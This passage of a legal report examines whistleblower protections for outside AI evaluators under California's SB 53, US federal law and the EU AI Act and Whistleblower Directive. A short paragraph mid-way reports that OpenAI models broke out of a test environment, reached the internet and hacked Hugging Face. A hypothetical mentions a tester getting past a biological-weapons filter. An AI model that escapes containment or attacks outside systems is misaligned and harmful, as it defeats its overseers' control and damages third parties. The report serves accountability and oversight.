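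Members of METR's embedded team have a much weaker case for counting as Anthropic's employees. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and assessing risk is arguably part of its usual business. But METR hired them, pays them and directs their work, and takes no money from Anthropic. Accenture's evaluators are slightly closer to being Anthropic's employees because Anthropic pays for their work, though Accenture presumably still hires and supervises them.

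A good evaluation agreement keeps the developer from controlling the evaluator, and that lack of control is also the best evidence that the evaluator is not the developer's employee. An evaluator who went to court to prove she was Anthropic's employee would have to argue that the company directed her work, which would give critics a reason to doubt everything she had published about it.

She does have one kind of protection as an employee of METR, because section 1102.5 covers reports of breaches by others as well as by the employee's own employer. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc.* (2015), a California appeals court upheld a verdict for a woman whose employer, a dental practice, dismissed her after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. If a METR employee in California reported a breach by Anthropic to the Attorney General, METR probably could not dismiss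 her for making the report, although the exemption for trade secrets might apply. Section 1102.5 would not stop Anthropic from removing her from its offices or suing over the nondisclosure agreement.

### One survey sentence, three people

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report misstated the result of its staff survey by counting one missing answer as a no. Did this misstatement violate SB 53?

Anthropic's statement about the survey probably did not violate SB 53. It does concern how Anthropic assesses risk, though the survey was about automating research, which is not itself one of the act's three routes to catastrophe. It was also misleading about one employee's answer. But METR thought the mistake did not affect the report's key conclusion, so a court might well find it immaterial. Anthropic could also rely on the good-faith exception, since it believed the employee had been answering a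 different question.

The case would be stronger if Anthropic knowingly repeated the sentence. Suppose it printed the same claim about the February survey in a new risk report after METR had explained the mistake, and the new report relied heavily on the survey. (This is invented.) Three people notice:

| | What they may report | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety employee at Anthropic | The sentence and the confidential survey answers, as a suspected breach of SB 53 | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Anthropic may not punish her or enforce a contract against the report |
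| An embedded evaluator from METR | To Anthropic, anything; to others, only what her contract allows or what is already public | Anthropic, and the public through METR's review | None under SB 53; section 1102.5 may protect her job at METR |
| An academic with no ties to Anthropic | Anything she can work out from public documents | Anyone, including the Attorney General and the press | She needs none for a contract, but defamation law still applies |

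The safety employee keeps her protection even if the Attorney General decides that the sentence was immaterial, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it was material. She should probably report it as a misleading statement rather than as a danger to the public, because a miscounted answer is poor evidence that anyone is about to get hurt. Section 1107.1 would not protect her for anything she gave to a newspaper.

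The evaluator may know just as much as the employee. She might persuade a court that Anthropic can't use a nondisclosure agreement to hide a breach of the law, but she would bear the risk of losing. Once METR has published its finding with Anthropic's permission, she can send the Attorney General a copy of the review without that risk, because it reveals nothing that is still confidential.

The academic would also learn of the mistake from METR's review, because nothing else made it public. She can send the review to the Attorney General with a letter explaining why the new sentence breaks the law. She can't demand a reply or sue Anthropic for the penalty herself.

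If the flaw had led to a critical safety incident, all three could also report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must provide a way for any member of the public to do so. The office is required to review only the reports that developers send. A misleading sentence alone does not count as a critical safety incident, and this part of the act does not release an evaluator from her contract.

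### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The best-known allegations of SB 53 violations have come from outsiders working from public documents. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the February dispute over a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.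 Nathan Calvin of Encode, who read the same documents, disagreed that they were ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, the public could not fully check the second half of its defence. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for autonomous work. A safety employee with access to the internal discussions could have told the Attorney General how confident the staff were.

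The September allegation depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers for four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations in the year.

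OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied with the act. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. That defence is weakest on loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk.

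OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If so, the question is whether its system cards adequately summarised its assessments, as the act requires. If it never assigned them, it appears to have broken its own framework. An outsider can see that the tiers are missing but can't tell which happened. If a court found three violations, the penalty would be at most three million dollars.

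Neither Nolan nor Forlini mentions a formal complaint to the state. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Enforcement and amendments so far

As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. These summaries may show whether anyone is using the new protections, but they will not have to include complaints from outsiders such as the Midas Project.

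In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. In August, after those models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. SB 53 did not cover the attack, which Wiener called a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires that someone was hurt or that the damage was catastrophic. A covered employee could still have reported the hack as evidence of danger if she reasonably believed that a similar attack might do a billion dollars of damage.

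California does not appear to have amended SB 53 before its 2026 legislative session ended. It did pass two laws about outside assessors, which Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. In *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), WilmerHale expects third-party audits to become increasingly important in how companies comply with AI law.

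More auditors will not necessarily mean more reports to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while the government checks their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Protecting evaluators who report would help achieve both goals.

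AB 1405 may instead restrict auditors further. The March 2026 version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have forbidden auditors to disclose information without authorisation. If the final law has the same rule and no exception for reports to the Attorney General, a registered auditor who finds a misleading safety claim will be bound by both contract and statute to keep it confidential.

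## US federal laws that can protect an outside reviewer

Federal law gives limited protection to some of the people California's SB 53 leaves out. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that no single federal statute protects all whistleblowers, and that the rules for private companies mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. A few of those rules also protect people the developer doesn't employ.

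If a reviewer takes a confidential finding to the authorities, the developer may sue her or end her access, and her own employer may dismiss her to stay on good terms with the developer. Federal law protects her best against a lawsuit, less well against dismissal, and least against loss of access.

### Immunity under trade-secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. It also protects people who report wrongdoing, in section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code. That section (Government Publishing Office, *Exceptions to prohibitions*) gives an individual immunity from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law if she reveals a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. She must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".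 She may also use the secret in a court filing under seal.

A reviewer doesn't have to work for the developer to have this immunity, and the suspected violation can be of state law. Suppose an evaluator from METR believes Anthropic has made a misleading statement that breaches SB 53. SB 53 doesn't protect her, but she could send the confidential evidence to California's Attorney General without liability under trade-secret law. She could also show it to her own lawyer first and ask whether it looks like a breach.

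The officials have to be American, however, so a report to Liam Byrne's committee in the House of Commons, the UK's AI Security Institute or the European AI Office would fall outside the immunity. A report by METR as an organisation would probably fall outside it too, because the immunity applies to an "individual". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court decided that this word meant a human being in a different statute, and called this its ordinary meaning.

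PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes that the immunity doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get evidence. A reviewer may also have to prove why she took the evidence. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of its documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but the court refused to dismiss the case at the outset because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report a violation.

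### Does the immunity defeat a nondisclosure agreement?

A developer that can't sue for misuse of trade secrets may sue for breach of contract over the same email. The wording of section 1833(b) favours the developer here, because the section gives immunity under "trade secret law", while a claim on a nondisclosure agreement arises under contract law.

The reviewer's best argument comes from another part of the section, which requires an employer to mention the immunity in any contract governing trade secrets or other confidential information that it signs with an employee, contractor or consultant. It would be odd for Congress to make companies announce a right in the same contract that takes it away. But an employer that leaves out the notice loses only the chance to claim extra damages and legal fees in a trade-secret case, which suggests that Congress was thinking about trade-secret claims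 and not about contracts. No appeals court appears to have settled the point.

The reviewer could also rely on the older principle that courts won't enforce a contract that violates public policy. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972), the operators of an oil well hired a company to survey it and keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted under a neighbour's land. The surveyors told the neighbour, and the operators sued them. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise of confidentiality, because doing so would have helped conceal a crime.

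The surveyors, like AI evaluators, were outsiders who had promised secrecy to the company they were checking. But taking a neighbour's oil was a crime, while a misleading statement under SB 53 leads only to a civil penalty. A court would probably still sympathise with a reviewer who gave the Attorney General a few relevant pages about a plausible breach, though probably less if she had copied a whole archive. The developer might also struggle to show a loss, since its competitors would learn nothing from a confidential report to an official. But she would have to pay a lawyer to make these arguments, and the developer could end her access in the meantime.

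### SEC Rule 21F-17

Rule 21F-17(a) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, prohibits anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication. The only exempt agreements are certain ones about the legal representation of a client.

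The rule doesn't mention employers or employees. After the SEC used it against a broker-dealer and two investment advisers for impeding their clients, Bishop observed in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that it could seemingly apply to anyone. The law firm Paul Hastings advises financial firms to check their agreements with investors as well. An AI developer and an outside evaluator also fit the rule's wording.

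In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid an $18 million penalty over settlements with its customers. The settlements let customers answer the SEC's questions but did not let them contact the SEC on their own initiative. OpenAI's published contract excerpts have a similar gap, because their exception for disclosures required by law doesn't cover voluntary reports to the SEC. The full contracts may allow such reports. If they don't, OpenAI would have trouble distinguishing its terms from J.P. Morgan's.

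The rule protects the reviewer's conversation with the SEC, but not her position at the developer. The Dodd-Frank Act, which led to the rule, forbids retaliation, but the SEC (2011) describes this as a ban on retaliation by employers. METR's evaluators at Anthropic work for METR, not Anthropic. If Anthropic warned them that anyone who contacted the SEC would lose access, the warning might count as an action to impede them. It is less clear that the rule would apply if Anthropic gave no warning but ended the arrangement after they contacted the SEC.

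The rule also does not help someone who wants to warn journalists, Congress or another regulator. It protects individuals, so METR might not be able to rely on it for a report in its own name. The SEC's regulations on awards likewise do not count companies or other organisations as whistleblowers (SEC, 2014).

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

AI companies first encountered this rule in disputes with their employees. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing almost $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks that didn't involve lawbreaking.

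In July, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. The law firm KKC, which represented anonymous AI whistleblowers, calls the agreements illegal in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. KKC is not neutral, because it makes its money from such cases. Senator Chuck Grassley's office was more cautious, saying that he wrote to Sam Altman about the "alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs". OpenAI said at the time that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against the company.

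OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in 2024, but the rule can apply to private companies, because they sell securities to investors too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Rule 21F-17 therefore already applied to Anthropic before it listed its shares in November 2026. The listing matters because Anthropic now makes many more statements to investors, in its prospectus and then in regular reports, and some of them concern safety research. In the prospectus, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. If a prospectus contains a materially false statement, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

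Suppose a publicly traded developer says in its annual report that no tester has got past its biological weapons filter, although a reviewer did so a month earlier and told the company. A reasonable investor would probably want to know about the failure if it could lead the government to restrict the company's best-selling model. The reviewer could report this to the SEC, and the developer could not lawfully use her nondisclosure agreement to stop her. She wouldn't need to prove a violation, because the rule covers possible ones.

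Much of a risk report consists of opinions, which are harder to challenge than facts. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion in an offering document can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer. A developer might similarly mislead investors if it told them "we believe the risk is very low" but had only asked a few engineers whether they thought the chance was under 50%. It would face much less legal risk if it had described the survey accurately.

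Leaving something out is not automatically fraud either. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't breach the part of the main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements. An omission breaches that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that never mentions its filter to investors may therefore be in a better legal position than one that praises it.

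No public SEC case appears to concern a developer's claims about catastrophic risk. The closest cases are about companies that exaggerated what their technology did. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. Those claims were about the product customers were paying for. It would be harder to show that investors cared about a claim in a long safety document, especially if the claim concerned a small experiment.

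### Lawson v. FMR and contractors' employees

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose outside accountants had known about some of its problems. Section 806 forbids companies with publicly traded shares, and their contractors, subcontractors and agents, from punishing "an employee" for reporting what she reasonably believes is securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. She may report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor.

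For years it was unclear whether "an employee" in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act included someone who worked for a public company's contractor. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that the act protects contractors' employees too. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds, which were public but had no employees of their own. Lawson had raised concerns about how the companies accounted for costs, and Zang about errors in a draft document for the SEC. Both said their employers had retaliated.

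The ruling protects an employee against her own employer, the contractor. If someone at Accenture reported that Anthropic was deceiving its shareholders, Accenture could not dismiss her for it, but Anthropic could still end Accenture's contract. She might argue that the act also binds Anthropic, since it mentions public companies first. But the Court reasoned that the act's punishments, such as dismissal and demotion, are normally things an employer does to its own staff. Anthropic can't demote an Accenture employee, though it can keep her out of its offices.

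Accenture is clearly a contractor, because Anthropic pays it for its work. METR is a harder case because it takes no money from AI companies, though it has an agreement with Anthropic and works there for months at a time. The act doesn't define "contractor" or exclude nonprofits. In *Lawson*, the US government suggested that the contractor's work should take a significant period and that the report should concern that work. METR's team could meet both conditions. But a court might think that a contractor provides a service to the company, while METR mostly serves the public. METR's staff probably have the better argument, though nobody seems to have tested it.

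METR's reviewers may not need protection from being dismissed for exposing a fraud, since METR has little reason to dismiss them unless it badly wants to keep its access to the developer. The protection would matter more at a consultancy if the developer is one of its large clients.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes how narrowly officials read section 806 before *Lawson*. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress extended section 806 to subsidiaries in 2010. A reviewer who relies on a broad reading of "contractor" will probably face a similar dispute over whether the law covers them.

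### Federal crimes and federal contracts

Section 1513(e) of Title 18, a criminal law, applies whether or not the developer employs the reviewer. It prohibits harming anyone, including by interfering with their livelihood, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A developer that cancelled a freelance tester's contract because she had told the FBI about a fraud could be guilty. But only prosecutors can bring a case, and they must prove that the developer meant to retaliate. The law doesn't cover reports to a state official or a member of Congress.

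Section 4712 of Title 41 also protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken the law. They can report to Congress, an inspector general or certain other federal officials. This could help an evaluator whose organisation tests a model under a federal contract or grant, though again the law mostly restrains her own employer.

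Congress is close to strengthening this protection. On 21 May the Senate passed a bill to protect whistleblowers, including contractors, from reprisals ordered by federal employees (Congressional Record, 2026). The House later passed its own version, which leaves out contractors to the intelligence agencies (FedManager, *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*). The two chambers must still agree on one text. On 30 November the House postponed a vote after a member objected that too few colleagues were present (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026).

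### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

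A protected person could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with the power to act. If her employer retaliated, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and go to court if the Secretary had not decided the case within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and twice her lost pay. She could not lose these rights by signing a contract.

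The bill covers much more than SB 53 does, so an engineer would not have to guess whether an accident would injure more than 50 people. But it would do little for most outside reviewers because it defines an "employer" as someone who pays the whistleblower in exchange for her work.

The bill would protect a freelance biologist against OpenAI if OpenAI paid her to test a model. If she did the same tests but declined the fee, it probably would not protect her, unless free use of the models counted as payment. It would protect a METR evaluator against METR, which pays her, and an Accenture consultant against Accenture, but it would protect neither against Anthropic. For these two, the bill would work much like *Lawson*, except that it would cover dangers as well as fraud and would not require the developer to be a public company.

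The original bill already protects independent contractors as well as employees, although Sayidali and colleagues praise a later version for extending protection to contractors. The original bill does not cover people who work for another organisation.

To remedy this, Gitau and colleagues propose that Congress protect anyone whom a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract, paid or not. With both changes, the law would prohibit Anthropic from removing a METR evaluator for reporting a danger. The law could also protect METR itself, because they suggest replacing "individual" with "person", which in federal law normally includes organisations.

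Gitau and colleagues also want to remove the words about failing to "appropriately respond". Under the current draft, a whistleblower may have to show both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly. A developer could answer that it had held two meetings about the problem and opened a file. Gitau and colleagues expect courts to need years to decide what an appropriate response is, and until then a whistleblower would not know whether the law protected her.

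The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Senate sent it to its health and labor committee in 2025, and it was still pending in August. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The whistleblower amendment does not appear to have been adopted. If it isn't part of the final defence bill, its sponsors will have to start again after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

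### Bills that would change the reviewer's job

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, includes whistleblower protections for employees. It would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could override state laws on frontier developers. Outside reviewers could be worse off as a result, because if SB 53's ban on misleading statements no longer applied, they would have one fewer violation they could report under the trade-secret immunity.

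The same two representatives then introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which deals with reviewers more directly. It would require the largest developers to undergo assessment by independent verification organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. These organisations would send their reports to a Commerce official, and the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. This reporting requirement is close to the bank auditor's duty to report to a supervisor.

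The bill would also give a licensed organisation a strong reason to be frank. Today an evaluator risks losing its access if it criticises a developer. Under the bill, a licensed organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

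Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed organisation would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, but not from a lawsuit for breach of confidence. However, a report that the law requires is much easier to defend than a voluntary one. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, does not appear to contain whistleblower protections. People who report have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. It protects employees, former employees and some individual contractors who report a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A freelancer who tests models for one developer in New York may have better protection than she would in California. A METR employee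 would still have the usual problem that the developer isn't her employer.

### Routes, and findings that fit none of them

| Route | Who can use it | What they can report, and to whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | A suspected breach of any law, in confidence, to an American official or a lawyer | A lawsuit for breach of contract; loss of access |
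| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | A possible securities violation, to SEC staff | Loss of access after the report |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules, to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | The developer can end the contractor's work |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Anyone | Truthful information about a possible federal crime, to a federal law enforcement officer | Only prosecutors can enforce it |
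| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of federal contractors and grant recipients | A danger to the public, or misconduct connected with federal money, to Congress or certain federal officials | Mostly binds the reviewer's own employer |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Employees, and contractors whom the developer pays directly | A breach of federal law, a badly handled danger or a security weakness, to officials, Congress or a manager | Binds only whoever pays the reviewer |

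The federal protections now in force would not cover most of METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports. The examples below assume that the developer was honest and described its evidence accurately, and that no federal contract is involved.

| Finding | Why no current route fits |
|---|---|
| A survey cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance, so it doesn't support the words "very low". | Weak reasoning breaks no law. |
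| The developer miscounted one answer, and the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. | The error is probably too small to be material. |
| The reviewer thinks a model has crossed a warning threshold, and the developer disagrees. | Competent people can read the evidence either way. |
| A monitor misses a dangerous kind of behaviour, and the developer has made no misleading claim about it. | There is a danger but no violation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might cover it. |
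| The developer removed the best evidence from a review. | The contract allowed the cut. |

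## European Union reporting channels and protection for contractors

An embedded evaluator has better legal protection in the European Union than in the United States. EU law can protect her against the developer as well as her own employer, and it lifts her duty of confidence if she reports a breach in the right way. But these protections apply only if she reports a breach of EU law, and it isn't always clear which rule an overstated safety claim would break.

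### How the AI Act protects people who report

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) applies the Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) to reports of breaches of the Act, which has no whistleblower rules of its own.

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that came into force in late July, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks additions and deletions in the text, shows none in Article 87. The AI Office also gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as Claude and GPT) on 2 August.

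A directive sets out what the laws of EU member states must achieve, so a whistleblower normally relies on national law. That law must give at least the protection in the Directive.

### Who has protection, and against whom

The Directive covers people in the private or public sector who learn of a breach through their work. These include employees, self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, and anyone who works under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers people who have since left, and applicants who learned of the breach while being interviewed.

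This list is only a minimum, which helps METR's staff. Under American securities law, they might have to prove that METR is Anthropic's "contractor". The Directive doesn't require this, because it covers breaches in any organisation a person is in contact with through her work. An academic who finds a contradiction in a published system card has no contract with the developer to worry about, but she is probably outside the Directive, which covers only work in which a person could suffer retaliation for reporting.

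The Directive forbids retaliation by anyone in a work-related context. Besides dismissal, its examples of retaliation include blacklisting, loss of business, and early cancellation of a contract for services. It also protects the organisation that employs the whistleblower. If a developer ended METR's access because an evaluator had reported to the AI Office, both the evaluator and METR might have a claim.

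In court, a reviewer would have to show only that she made a report and then suffered some harm. The court would then presume retaliation unless the developer proved that it had a good reason for its action. This makes it riskier for a developer to drop a reviewer and blame a tight schedule. However, the presumption applies to harm "suffered by the reporting person", so if METR sued over its own losses, it might have to prove that the report led to them. METR also can't make a protected report in its own name, because the Directive defines a reporting person as a human being.

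### What the reporter has to believe

To be protected, a contractor needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers. She keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong. She can also report a reasonable suspicion, a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. Member states must provide penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

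A "breach" can include conduct that complies with a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, a developer that must give the AI Office its test results might hide one alarming failure in 5,000 pages of routine logs so that officials will miss it. Even if every page is accurate, an evaluator could reasonably report this as an attempt to defeat the rule's purpose.

This is still narrower than a right to report danger, because the Directive doesn't cover a dangerous practice that complies with the letter and purpose of every rule.

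### Reporting inside the company or to an authority

Private organisations with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. They must open it to their own workers and may open it to outsiders such as contractors' staff. An EU evaluation organisation the size of METR, which has about 35 employees, would not normally need a channel, and the developer could keep its own closed to evaluators. The evaluators could still go straight to an authority, because whistleblowers don't have to report internally first.

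| | Internal channel | National authority | AI Office's whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the report | Within 7 days | Within 7 days | Within 7 working days |
| Tells the person whether it can handle the case | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | Within 14 working days |
| Gives feedback | Within 3 months of acknowledging the report | Within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | Within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |

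The Directive sets the deadlines in the first two columns. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) gives those for the AI Office. A person who reports to an EU body such as the AI Office qualifies for protection under the same conditions as someone who reports to a national authority.

### When a whistleblower may go public

Article 15 of the Directive protects a person who publishes her information in any of three situations:

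- She has reported to an authority, which has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, or that reporting to one would put her at risk of retaliation.

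If an evaluator reported a breach to the AI Office on 1 March and the Office did nothing, she could normally publish at the start of June, or in September if the case justified the longer period. The Directive doesn't define "appropriate action", so an investigation still under way after three months might well count, even if the misleading claim remains on the developer's website.

An evaluator would have a good argument for publishing at once if she thought a model could soon help someone make a biological weapon, but not if she had found a miscounted survey answer, even one miscounted deliberately, because such errors rarely put anyone in immediate danger.

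### What happens to the nondisclosure agreement

Under Article 21, a person who reports or publishes in line with the Directive does not breach "any restriction on disclosure of information" and is not liable for doing so, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. The rule covers both trade secrets and breach of contract, so it settles the question that American trade-secret immunity leaves open. Article 24 prevents a developer from removing this protection by contract.

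The word "necessary" limits how much a contractor can hand over. Ten pages of a test log may be necessary to prove that a reported figure is false, but the whole project folder probably isn't. The Directive also leaves in place national rules on classified information and lawyers' confidential advice, and it doesn't excuse crimes such as hacking into a server to get the evidence.

Authorities that receive a report may not use or disclose trade secrets beyond what they need to follow it up, and they generally may not reveal the whistleblower's identity without her consent.

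### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. The European Commission says it is for people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model, or of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. Pingen reports that employees, contractors and shareholders qualify. METR's embedded evaluators should qualify too, since their connection to Anthropic is professional.

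A whistleblower can use the tool to write in any official EU language and attach documents. She can stay anonymous while following the case and answering questions through a secure inbox. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter because technical evidence nearly always raises questions, such as whether a log covers one version of a model or three.

*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), says that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports people who want to report problems at AI companies, thinks the design is strong but says it cannot verify the protections in practice. It also discloses that it gave the AI Office limited advice on the channel's policies.

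Anonymity offers less protection when only a few people have seen the evidence. If a developer showed the log of a filter test to six evaluators, and the AI Office asks for that log by its exact date, the developer can guess where the tip came from. The whistleblower may be safer if she suggests that the office ask for a broader set of records, such as the logs of every test of the filter that quarter.

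According to AIWI, the Commission says it also welcomes information about other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The tool therefore accepts some reports that the Directive doesn't protect. An evaluator who sends a confidential warning about a lawful but dangerous practice may breach her nondisclosure agreement, even if the AI Office replies to her.

For the tool's first eight months, many people who reported breaches of the AI Act itself also had no legal protection against retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke nondisclosure agreements to report such breaches would not be protected before 2 August 2026. Some breaches already fell under other EU laws that the Directive covered, such as those on product safety or privacy.

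### Complaints from outsiders

The AI Office also has a complaints tool that anyone can use, even without a professional connection to the company. Complainants must give their names and contact details. The tool implements Article 85 of the AI Act, under which any person or organisation may complain about a breach.

Academics and campaign groups cannot use the AI Office's complaints tool to report a misleading claim about a frontier model, because the European Commission excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. The tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, these are mainly systems built by the company that made the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A user could complain that a developer's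 chatbot does not disclose that it is an AI, but not that the developer assessed the model's risks badly.

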